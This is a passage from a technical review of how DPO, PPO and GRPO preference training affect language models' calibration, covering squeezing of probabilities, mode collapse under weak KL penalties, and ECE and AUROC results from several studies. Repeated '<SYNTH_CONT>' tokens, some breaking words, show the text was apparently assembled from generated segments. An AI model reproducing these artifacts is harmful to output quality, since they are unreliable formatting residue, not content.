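The four-token example leaves out the half of a DPO update that pushes the chosen token up. Suppose the third token is the chosen one, both tokens compete for the same position, and training can set each logit freely. A unit step then adds 1 to the chosen token's logit and subtracts 1 from the rejected token's, while the changes to the other logits cancel. The chosen token rises from 0.09 to 0.21 and the favourite falls from 0.60 to 0.52. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation, but say that squeezing dominates when the two tokens follow dissimilar contexts.

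More generally, a small step changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

|g_w|² − g_w · g_l

where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. With free logits at a single position, this equals 1 minus the chosen token's probability plus the rejected token's, which is always positive. The chosen token always gains.

In a real model, all responses share the same parameters, so the expression can be negative. Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.8. The log-probability of the chosen response then changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and that of the rejected response by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. Both fall, but the loss still improves because the margin between them grows by 1.8.

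This happens even with one-word answers because the chosen and rejected words can share internal features. A language model summarises the context in an internal vector, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the token's own output vector. Suppose "No" has the output vector (1, 0), "Never" has (1, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, −0.5). Training the context vector to favour "No" over "Never" moves it along their difference, (0, −1). The first coordinate, which separates both words from "Yes", cancels because they share it. The move leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. If the probabilities of "No", "Yes" and "Never" were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they become 0.82, 0.16 and 0.02.

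In longer responses, the model predicts the chosen and rejected tokens from different preceding text after the first word that differs. The softmax terms then no longer cancel exactly, and pushing down an unlikely token in the rejected response can shift probability toward tokens that were already likely. How much this affects the chosen response depends on how similar the model's internal vectors are in the two contexts.

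Razin and colleagues turned this dependence into a score for each pair, H_w · H_l − |H_w|², where H_w and H_l are the sums of the internal vectors along the chosen and rejected responses. The score has the same form as the expression above with its sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability. They ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the ranking by score exactly matched the ranking by displacement. Chosen responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one. The number of differing words, which Pal and colleagues had suspected, didn't predict displacement in this test.

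The score also helped with the refusal problem. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss also raised them, but by less.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, also found that training on one pair had different effects from training on many. After a single step on one pair, the chosen response gained probability, the rejected one lost it, and unrelated responses barely changed. After a step on a whole batch, many chosen responses lost probability, which they attribute partly to updates for one response affecting others with related meanings. The single-pair result doesn't contradict the drops in the table, because Razin and colleagues measured the largest drop over a whole run rather than the effect of one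 step.

### Sharpening and collapse in later work

Studies from 2025 and 2026 examine why the push against rejected responses is so damaging. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, attributes this to rejected responses that the model already gives low probability. These responses add little to the loss, but DPO often doesn't weaken their gradient enough, so they keep distorting the model's other predictions. This fits the slow decline of σ(−βM) when β is small.

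*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces squeezing to the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, where the push against a rejected response grows fastest. When a toy model was trained to pick the first of three options and the second was then pushed down, the second and third both lost probability to the first. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, an optimizer that counteracts growth in the steep directions raised the probability of chosen responses and stopped the model's most confident responses from gaining more. Together with Ren and Sutherland's change to SFT, these results are good evidence that the push against rejected responses causes the sharpening.

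Squeezing also occurs in reinforcement learning. *SPS* (2026) describes low-reward samples pushing tokens down in much the same way, and the 2025 thesis discusses correct responses that gain too little probability, or even lose some, under GRPO. PPO also lowers the probability of poorly scored samples, so squeezing alone doesn't show that DPO distorts confidence more than PPO does. The strength of the effect may still differ, because PPO pushes down responses the model has just generated, which are less likely to have low probability.

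Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found a more extreme failure in which the winning token had started out very unlikely. They mainly used a relative of DPO that ranks responses by average log-probability per token, without a reference model. Under this loss, 14 of 17 base models ended up repeating one token or forms of one word. Llama-2-7B picked the best of four unseen responses 99.5% of the time, but 89% of the probability lost by other tokens went to the meaningless string "textt". The original models had typically ranked such tokens 17 to 39 natural-log units below their most likely token.

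The cause was a shift in the models' internal vectors that was nearly the same for chosen and rejected responses. It lowered both scores by 15 to 65 units per token but changed the margin between them by less than 3, so the ranking loss hardly penalised it. Adding the shift to an untreated model reproduced the collapse, but random shifts of the same size did not.

Ordinary DPO also produced a shared shift but caused no collapse, even with three times the usual training. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of collapse to the small margin per token at which DPO stops separating the two responses. Because DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, a margin of 22 over 200 tokens is only 0.11 per token. Their result is therefore more a warning about related losses than an explanation of DPO's overconfidence, but it does show that a model can have excellent preference accuracy and badly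 distorted probabilities.

### Can displacement explain poor calibration?

Sharpening can cause overconfidence even when the chosen response gains no probability. Suppose the four tokens in the squeezing example are the options of a multiple-choice question, and the model's top option is right on 60% of such questions. The step raises the model's confidence in that option from 0.60 to 0.68 without changing its answers, so its ECE, calculated on the top option only, rises from 0 to 0.08.

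Xie and colleagues' explanation works better for their measure of confidence, which rescales probabilities over the permitted labels. On a yes-or-no question, this confidence depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Suppose training on "Yes" over "No" lowers their raw probabilities from 0.90 and 0.09 to 0.30 and 0.003, with the remainder going to other tokens. Rescaled confidence in "Yes" rises from 0.91 to 0.99, even though its raw probability falls by two thirds. A wider margin between the two labels therefore raises confidence whether or not displacement occurs. With four options the argument is weaker, because a preference pair includes only two of them and a third may gain the most probability.

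DPO can therefore sharpen a model's preference between the two responses in a pair, but it doesn't always move probability toward the chosen one. Squeezing fits the tracked probabilities better. Its link to calibration is still an inference, because the displacement studies mainly report log-probabilities, refusal rates and comparisons of answer quality. Xie and colleagues compare training methods on accuracy, AUROC and ECE, but they infer the mechanism from the form of the loss. None of these results links the size of the displacement to a change in ECE.

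Questions on which the annotators and the SFT model prefer different answers would help separate the two explanations. Confidence should rise in the annotators' answer if DPO pushes probability toward chosen responses, and in the answer the model already favoured if squeezing dominates. When the two answers are the same, both explanations predict the same increase, so overall ECE can't distinguish them. Researchers would need to record the raw and rescaled probabilities of every option throughout training, along with ECE and AUROC on questions outside the training data.

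Razin and colleagues' intervention could test whether overconfidence requires displacement. If training on low-scoring pairs, which makes chosen responses more likely, raises ECE as much as training on high-scoring pairs, which makes them less likely, then displacement is not necessary. Ren and Sutherland's intervention, which makes rejected responses more likely before DPO, could test whether squeezing is responsible. If it is, the intervention should reduce the rise in ECE at the same accuracy.

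## What does training on the model's own samples do to confidence?

Training on its own samples can make a model almost certain of an answer that the reward model scores only slightly above another. The KL penalty counters this, but PPO-based RLHF can still make a model overconfident in this way if the penalty is too weak. PPO also has protections that offline DPO lacks, because the responses it makes less likely are mostly ones the model would actually write, and it can correct responses that appear in no preference pair. Experiments suggest that on-policy training keeps a model closer to its starting point, but nearly all of them measured quality, drift or diversity rather than calibration.

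### One PPO update

Suppose the reward model gives a sampled response a score of 2.0, and the response is 20 times as likely under the current model as under the reference model. The log of 20 is about 3, so at β = 0.1 the KL penalty is 0.3 and the reward falls to 1.7. The average of this log-ratio over many samples from the current model estimates the KL divergence in the RLHF objective.

In PPO, the advantage is how much better the response did than the value network predicted. If the network predicted 1.5 and the response scored 1.7, the advantage is +0.2, and the update makes the response's tokens more probable.

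PPO often takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples, and it uses clipping to keep those steps from going too far. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. PPO maximises

min( ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. At ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage earns no further credit once it is 20% more probable, and pushing down a token with a negative advantage earns none once it is 20% less probable. This restrains each round of updates but not the total. A token that gains 20% in each of ten rounds goes from a probability of 0.10 to 0.62.

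### How a slight advantage becomes near-certainty

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three answers to a question, and the answers' rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. The probability-weighted average reward is 0.87, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus that average.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Expected change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | +0.13 | +0.078 |
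| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.03 | +0.009 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.087 |

The last column is the probability multiplied by the advantage, leaving out the step size. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives this rule for gradient ascent on the average reward and points out that it creates a feedback loop. An answer that is already likely gets a larger update for the same advantage, which makes it even more likely.

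B is nearly as good as A and better than C, but within a few updates the average reward passes 0.9, B's advantage turns negative, and training starts to lower B's probability too. With steps of size 1 and no KL penalty, A's probability reaches about 76% after 10 updates, 91% after 40 and 96% after 100, and it passes 99% before the 400th.

A becomes more likely relative to B even if B's reward is also 1. Both then have an advantage of 0.1, but A's logit rises by 0.06 and B's by only 0.03. This requires at least one worse answer, because if all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO in a small grid world with four equally rewarding regions, and the model ended up almost entirely in one of them. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred, the model covered all four.

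They call the collapse inevitable, but their theorem covers only training that maximises average reward. A KL penalty changes the objective so that training can converge before the collapse. The table shows where it converges for the three answers, using the formula for the optimum that PPO and DPO share.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 16% | under 0.001% |
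| 0.05 | 94% | 6% | close to 0 |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 0.002% | close to 0 |

At β = 0.1, training stops when A's probability reaches 84%, because A and B then have equal rewards after the penalty. The penalty lowers A's reward from 1 to 0.966 because A has become more likely than it was under the reference model, and raises B's from 0.9 to 0.966 because B has become less likely. If A is right on 60% of such questions, the model was calibrated on A before training and is now overconfident by 24 percentage points.

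The penalty therefore prevents near-certainty only if β is large enough compared with the differences in reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that common settings make a concentrated distribution the correct solution, whichever algorithm finds it. The project page for the paper's 2026 version gives β = 0.001 as a setting that leaves effectively one answer. At the optimum, answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had relative to each other under the reference model. When A and B have equal rewards, A's gain over B therefore comes from the path training takes, and the KL penalty would reverse it if training reached the optimum.

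*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that output diversity on planning tasks kept falling without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty preserved some diversity but lowered accuracy on the training data.

### GRPO and a direct measurement of calibration

GRPO replaces the value network with a comparison among samples. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and they are the same if the responses earn 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9. GRPO can therefore push as hard on a slight difference in reward, once the model no longer produces bad answers, as it did on a large one.

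In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) measured how this division affects calibration. They trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and the reward was the log of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The average reward is highest when the prediction matches the true probability. If something happens 70% of the time, predicting 70% gives an average reward of −0.61, and predicting 99% gives −1.39.

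One test used a toy model that chose a number from 1% to 99% for each of 20 categories of made-up questions. In the other, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE here compares the predicted probability with how often the outcome occurred.

| Algorithm | ECE, made-up questions | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |
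| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was almost identical across the algorithms, so it can't explain the gaps in ECE. On the made-up questions, the model trained with GRPO learned to predict 1% whenever the true probability was below 50% and 99% whenever it was above.

Suppose, for example, that an event happens 80% of the time and the model samples a group of two predictions, 90% and 95%. The 95% prediction gets slightly more reward than the other if the event happens and much less if it doesn't. Subtracting only the group's average reward gives the 95% prediction an advantage of +0.03 when the event happens and −0.35 when it doesn't. Its average advantage is −0.05, so training discourages it. Dividing by the standard deviation as well changes the two advantages to +1 and −1, which average +0.6, so training encourages the more overconfident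 prediction. Clipping did not bias the predictions in Bereket and Leskovec's toy test at either threshold they tried, 0.2 or 0.001.

PPO's good calibration in these tests shows that training on a model's own samples doesn't have to cause overconfidence. But this result depends on a reward designed to produce calibrated confidence. With such a reward, a model can put almost all its probability on writing "70%", and its stated confidence will still be calibrated. A reward model trained on preferences between chat replies doesn't guarantee this. The experiments used no preference data and did not include DPO, so they don't show whether DPO or PPO-based RLHF gives better calibration.

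Other on-policy methods also build the desired confidence into the reward. *MaD-RL* (2026) counts how often each answer appears among the model's samples and rewards the model for matching a known target distribution. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) adds a bonus of 4c(1 − c) for a stated confidence of c. The bonus is 1 at 50% confidence and 0.04 at 99%, which keeps the model away from the extremes but makes its confidence somewhat worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

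### Where DPO's updates differ

PPO rarely pushes down an unlikely response, because it trains on responses the model samples. DPO pushes down the rejected response every time its pair comes up, however unlikely the model is to write it. If pushing down unlikely responses strengthens the squeezing effect in practice, DPO should raise a model's confidence in the responses that were already most likely, and do so more when other models wrote the rejected responses than when the model wrote them itself. PPO should raise confidence mainly where rewards differ.

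The two methods also measure distance from the reference model on different text. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from 1% to 90%. PPO will sample it nine times out of ten, and each time the penalty is β × log 90, or 0.45 at β = 0.1. DPO computes log-ratios only for the responses in its pairs, so if this response isn't among them, the loss includes no such penalty. At the same β, a model trained with DPO should therefore drift further from the reference model and lose more of whatever calibration that model had.

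However, low drift does little to protect calibration. Raising confidence in an answer from 70% to 90% takes a KL divergence of only 0.12. If accuracy stays at 70%, the ECE of a previously calibrated model rises from 0 to 0.20.

PPO samples and scores any response that becomes likely, while DPO can't correct responses outside its dataset. Kim and colleagues prove that a model can reach the lowest possible DPO loss however it divides probability among those responses.

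Some of a DPO model's confident errors should therefore be answers that no annotator compared. Such errors would lower AUROC as well as raise ECE. A PPO-trained model should make fewer of these errors, unless its reward model scores the wrong answers too highly.

### What the comparisons found

DPO can raise the probability of responses missing from its preference data, even in a tiny experiment. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and left many responses out of the preference data. DPO raised the probability of one missing response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some missing responses too highly, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low under PPO. This supports the prediction about unseen responses, at least where the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the reward model's mistakes.

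The best evidence on drift comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions with four methods chosen to separate two possible causes of drift.

| Method | Trains on its own samples | Pushes wrong answers down |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Yes | No |
| SimPO | No | Yes |
| SFT | No | No |

Both on-policy methods matched the accuracy of SimPO and SFT on the new task, with much less KL divergence from the starting model, and kept more of the model's earlier abilities. The source of the data mattered more than whether training made wrong answers less likely, even though the GRPO runs had no explicit KL penalty.

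On-policy training would plausibly also preserve more of a model's original calibration, but Shenfeld and colleagues didn't measure calibration. SimPO is also an imperfect substitute for DPO. It has no reference model to limit drift, and its wrong answers came from another model, so a model trained with DPO might drift less.

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theory that seems to conflict with the feedback loop. They prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward, policy gradient training under certain conditions finds the successful model closest to the starting one. For example, if responses A and B pass and C fails, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so A stays twice as likely as B. The theories differ because Shenfeld and colleagues treat each update as discarding the failures and refitting the model to the remaining responses, whereas Sinha and colleagues follow small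 gradient steps on the logits. Real training is closer to small gradient steps, but a language model's shared parameters complicate both accounts.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of the data source more cleanly by keeping the loss the same. Models of 770 million parameters were trained with the IPO loss, either offline on a fixed preference dataset or online on fresh samples from the current model. A preference model trained on the fixed dataset labelled the fresh samples, and a larger model replaced human judges in the evaluation. On four datasets, the online models generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and their best results were better. The chosen responses in the fixed dataset became less probable under both kinds of training, but the drop was larger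 offline.

Tang and colleagues then saved every response from the on-policy runs, shuffled them and trained new models on them offline. These models should have matched the on-policy ones if the variety of the responses explained the advantage, but on most of the datasets they barely improved on ordinary offline training. The advantage seems to come from sampling from the model as it is at that point in training.

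However, offline training on the shuffled responses did about as well as on-policy training when the loss raised the probability of chosen responses without pushing down rejected ones. This fits the idea that pushing down responses the current model wouldn't write causes much of the damage, though that explanation wasn't tested directly, and the models were small by current standards.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods by training the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model with both methods on each of five preference datasets, the largest with 60,908 pairs. The table shows PPO's average lead over DPO in percentage points.

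| Ability | PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | −0.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Overall | +0.7 |

PPO's deficit in truthfulness came mostly from one dataset, Nectar, where it scored 8 points lower. On UltraFeedback, which gave the best results overall, PPO scored 2.2 points higher, so these results don't support a general claim that PPO makes models less truthful.

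These benchmarks measure quality, not calibration, but a calibration study could use nearly the same design. On MMLU, the accuracies of the DPO and PPO models trained on the same data were within 0.7 points of each other, so any large difference in their ECEs on that test would have to come from their confidence. Ivison and colleagues released the models, so other researchers could check. They would need to control the prompt carefully, because the PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning before answering, and reasoning in the prompt can change the probabilities on the answer letters.

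### Separating the loss from the source of the data

DPO can also be run online. In iterative DPO, the model writes new responses, a reward model or another judge labels them, the model trains on the new pairs, and the process repeats. This should reduce DPO's confidence problems if they come from training on responses the current model didn't write, but not if they come from the loss.

Training on the model's own samples has had mixed effects in tests of response quality. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* trained Llama-2-7B to prioritize safety over helpfulness, after SFT on safe responses. DPO on the original pairs produced safe responses 71.8% of the time. Iterative DPO reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, matching PPO's 99.6%. However, its helpfulness score after two rounds was −3.27, compared with −1.62 for ordinary DPO and 4.47 for PPO.

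On competitive programming problems, DPO did worse than SFT even with fresh samples. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO, but only 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after ordinary DPO. Test cases checked the programs, so unreliable labels probably don't explain DPO's poor results. Some difference between DPO and PPO other than the source of the data must contribute to the gap on this task.

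*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) suggests that the separate preference model accounts for part of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. A preference model trained on the original comparisons can't add information about what people prefer, but it can make that information easier to learn from. The paper compares how well the trained models estimate preference probabilities, which measures calibration to people's choices. A model could do well on this measure and still be overconfident about facts.

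A brief literature search found no study that reports the calibration of a model's answers after online or iterative DPO, though some may exist. Xie and colleagues measured calibration after DPO, but the rejected responses in their tests weren't the model's own. They were randomly chosen wrong labels for classification tasks and empty strings for mathematics and trivia questions. A capable model would almost never give an empty answer, so squeezing should be strongest under these conditions. Repeating the experiment with the model's own wrong answers as the rejected responses would show how much of the miscalibration came from the data and how much from the DPO loss.

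## What happens when the same model is trained both ways on the same data?

In the closest controlled comparison available, by Xie and colleagues, DPO and reinforcement learning left a model almost equally overconfident on multiple-choice tasks. DPO had the lower ECE because its answers were more accurate. The experiment is only a partial test because it used GRPO instead of PPO and right-or-wrong labels instead of human preferences. A literature search found no study that applies PPO and DPO separately to the same checkpoint, using the same human preferences, and then measures the calibration of the resulting models' own probabilities.

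### One model, three kinds of training

Xie and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open 4-billion-parameter chat model, and trained separate copies with SFT, GRPO and DPO for 1,600 steps each. They drew 5,000 training examples from each of seven tasks. Four tasks require the model to pick a label: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CommonsenseQA (questions with five options), AG News (sorting articles into four topics) and HellaSwag (choosing the best of four endings). The other three require a written answer: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), TriviaQA with retrieved documents, and TriviaQA without them.

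On the label tasks, confidence is the probability of the chosen label, rescaled over the permitted labels. On the other tasks, it is P(True), rescaled so that the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" sum to 1. The rescaling raised the starting model's average AUROC from 0.755 to 0.806. ECE uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

The three methods used the same questions in different ways. SFT trained the model to reproduce the right label or, for mathematics and trivia, a correct answer the model had written itself. SFT on GSM8K's original solutions cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while SFT on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

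DPO used the SFT responses as the chosen responses, with β = 0.05. The rejected response was a random wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia, an empty string. GRPO used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and sampled eight responses per question, with a reward of 1 for each correct response and 0 for each wrong one.

Xie and colleagues also trained the models on the self-evaluation question, teaching them to tell right answers to GSM8K and TriviaQA from wrong ones. All three methods therefore trained one of the confidence measures directly, which ordinary preference training doesn't do.

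The table shows the averages over the seven tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.18% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.00% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.58% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.28% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

DPO had a lower ECE than GRPO on all seven tasks. GRPO had the higher AUROC on four of them.

### Why DPO's ECE was lower on the label tasks

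A model that is 100% confident in every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. On every label task, each model's ECE was within one percentage point of its error rate.

| Task | GRPO errors | GRPO ECE | DPO errors | DPO ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 12.3% | 0.120 | 10.8% | 0.105 |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.8% | 0.189 | 18.2% | 0.172 |
| AG News | 11.2% | 0.108 | 10.5% | 0.101 |
| HellaSwag | 14.6% | 0.137 | 10.7% | 0.100 |

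In nine of the ten bins on each task, average confidence rounds to 1.000 under both methods. In one of those bins on CommonsenseQA, only 54% of GRPO's answers were correct. Both models had an average confidence of 99.4% over the four tasks, so DPO's average ECE was 1.9 points lower entirely because its accuracy was 1.9 points higher.

DPO's higher accuracy probably comes more from its training data than from how DPO affects confidence. On CommonsenseQA, the starting model's average confidence was already at least 0.994 in nine of the ten bins. At that level, all eight samples for a question give the same label about 95% of the time. They then earn the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from the question, even if all eight are wrong. Every DPO pair contains the right label, however unlikely the model was to choose it. Human preference pairs would help in the same way only where annotators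 know which answer is right.

### Did either method make calibration worse?

Xie and colleagues report in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". Both did much worse than SFT, but they lowered ECE relative to the starting model. GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged from the starting model, and only DPO's average AUROC fell. Xie and colleagues acknowledge in the text that ECE dropped because accuracy improved, and that this didn't fix the underlying problem.

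Results on the label tasks support that reading. Average confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.4% under both methods, but ECE fell because accuracy rose more, by 3.6 points under GRPO and 5.5 under DPO.

The small rise in confidence is weak evidence of how much damage either method can do, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been trained with GRPO and its confidence, at 98.5%, could hardly rise further. One method might inflate confidence much more than the other if both started from a calibrated SFT model, but this experiment could not detect that difference.

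### Confidence that jumps from 0 to 1

On the three written-answer tasks, GRPO was slightly more accurate than DPO, so DPO's lower ECE can't be due to higher accuracy. On TriviaQA, the difference in ECE comes largely from a single bin. The table shows the middle bins for the version without documents. Bin 1 holds the least confident answers and bin 10 the most confident.

| Bin | GRPO confidence | GRPO accuracy | DPO confidence | DPO accuracy |
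|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.000 | 30% | 0.000 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.011 | 44% | 0.294 | 42% |
| 6 | 0.959 | 67% | 1.000 | 62% |
| 7 | 1.000 | 79% | 1.000 | 88% |

Bin 5 adds 0.043 to GRPO's ECE and 0.012 to DPO's. That difference of 0.031 is larger than the total gap of 0.019 between the two methods, so GRPO is slightly better calibrated over the other nine bins. The same thing happens in one bin of the version with documents. DPO's average of 0.294 may mix answers near 0 with answers near 1, in which case different bins could reverse the ranking.

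On this task, both models are underconfident on some answers and overconfident on others. They give almost no confidence to many answers that are right 14% to 30% of the time, and almost complete confidence to others that are right about 65% of the time. These errors nearly cancel on average. DPO's mean confidence was 53%, the same as its accuracy, while GRPO's was 50% against an accuracy of 54%. The starting model averaged 72% confidence with 54% accuracy, so both methods removed most of the overall bias, but neither produced graded confidence.

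The training signal explains this pattern. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that always responds "Yes" when asked whether it is correct earns an average reward of 0.70. A model that responds "Yes" 70% of the time earns only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The average reward is highest when the model is completely certain of whichever response is more likely to be right, which switches from "No" to "Yes" at 50%. Xie and colleagues observed the jump in both models at about that point.

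The KL penalty was too weak to soften the jump. With a coefficient of 0.001, even a 51% chance that "Yes" is right multiplies its optimal odds by e^20, or nearly 500 million. For DPO at β = 0.05, labels that favour "Yes" 70% of the time multiply its optimal odds by (0.7/0.3)^20, or about 23 million. The optimum for SFT on the same labels is to give "Yes" a probability of 70%, which is calibrated.

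### DPO's poor ranking on GSM8K

DPO's lower average AUROC comes entirely from GSM8K, where AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.799 under GRPO and fell to 0.629 under DPO. Over the other six tasks, GRPO and DPO both average 0.811, and the starting model averages 0.812.

The drop on GSM8K would matter to anyone who uses confidence to decide which answers to check. The bin data show what share of all errors a reviewer would find by checking the 30% of answers with the lowest confidence.

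| Model | Errors found by checking 30% of answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 67% |
| After SFT | 87% |
| After GRPO | 77% |
| After DPO | 44% |

Checking answers at random would find 30%. Using the model's confidence after DPO to choose which answers to check is therefore only a little better than choosing at random, although DPO has a lower ECE than GRPO on the same task (0.047 against 0.052).

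Each model made about 80 errors on the 1,319 test problems, which gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. The choice of test questions is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 0.17, but random variation in training might. Xie and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds, so another DPO run could have given a different result. The study's smaller differences are even less certain. On CommonsenseQA, with about 1,200 questions, DPO's accuracy lead of 1.6 points is not much larger than the sampling error of each score.

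How the researchers recorded probabilities may also have hurt DPO's score. Their software kept only the 20 most likely tokens and counted the rest as zero. If "No" dropped out of the top 20, the rescaled confidence in "Yes" became exactly 1, so all such answers tied. DPO trains directly against the wrong label, so it could cause this more often than GRPO. The accuracy in DPO's nine most confident GSM8K bins is consistent with this explanation, varying between 93% and 98% with no steady trend. Recording the full probabilities of "Yes" and "No" would show whether the explanation is correct.

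The empty strings are another possible cause, but they can't fully explain the result. DPO also used empty rejected responses for TriviaQA, where its AUROC without documents rose from 0.829 to 0.851.

### SFT as a repair

The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the SFT run also tests the remedy Xie and colleagues recommend, which is to follow reinforcement learning with a short round of SFT on correct answers the model wrote itself. The SFT run cut average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised accuracy on five of the seven tasks, but accuracy on TriviaQA without documents fell from 54.2% to 52.5%. Some of the remaining calibration error was underconfidence, since the model's confidence on HellaSwag was slightly too low in every bin.

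They then tested whether the improved confidence was useful in practice. A system answered TriviaQA questions from memory and looked up documents only when confidence fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search from only 25% to 31%, because few answers had intermediate confidence. With the SFT model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model searched on 58% of questions and gained 18.75 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 19.75 if it had always searched.

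These tests used the same tasks as the training, including the self-evaluation question, so they don't show that the repair works on unfamiliar questions. Xie and colleagues also didn't apply SFT to the GRPO and DPO models they had trained. It may work just as well after DPO.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) independently supports the contrast between SFT and GRPO. It also started with a model whose confidence was mostly close to 1. SFT reduced ECE to around 7% on CommonsenseQA and about 4% on a content moderation task, while GRPO barely changed the distribution of confidence. GRPO was about 3% more accurate than SFT on average, whereas SFT was more accurate in Xie and colleagues' experiment. SFT's calibration advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on which method gains more accuracy.

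The result depends on the training target. *LoVeC* (2025) trained models to attach confidence scores to the statements in long answers, using GRPO with a reward based on how well the scores matched the facts. It also tested whether the models gave neighbouring score tokens similar probabilities. GRPO produced a clear numerical order, DPO a partial one, and SFT little or none. Reinforcement learning can therefore do better than SFT on this test when the reward itself scores confidence.

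### How well GRPO stands in for PPO

GRPO is an imperfect substitute for PPO, since models trained with PPO were far better calibrated than those trained with GRPO in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. But the reward in those experiments was designed to produce calibrated confidence, whereas the right-or-wrong reward in Xie and colleagues' experiment favours certainty under either algorithm. PPO might have moved the model towards certainty more slowly, or stopped further from it, but there is no reason to expect that it would have produced graded confidence.

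Even the effect of GRPO on AUROC varies between studies. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that AUROC fell steadily during GRPO training while test accuracy improved. The paper attributes this to updates that depend only on reward, rather than also on the model's uncertainty. Training on easy examples sharpens the output distribution, which makes both right and wrong answers more probable. Xie and colleagues found almost no change in average AUROC, perhaps because their model had already been through this kind of training, or because they trained it to judge its own answers.

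### Comparisons that include PPO

In one study, Abas and colleagues trained the same SFT models with PPO and with DPO, and reported calibration for both. They used two families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three random seeds per setting and 614,000 preference pairs. People labelled the pairs for dialogue and summarisation, and a language model labelled those for mathematics, reasoning and factual questions. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

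| Confidence | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 9.2 | 7.9 |

PPO has the smaller gap at every level, the opposite of what the ECEs in Xie and colleagues' experiment would lead one to expect. But the confidence scores here came from a separate verifier and, where its scores were available, a judge model. The figures therefore measure how well those systems' confidence matched the quality of the answers, and the trained models' own probabilities could behave quite differently.

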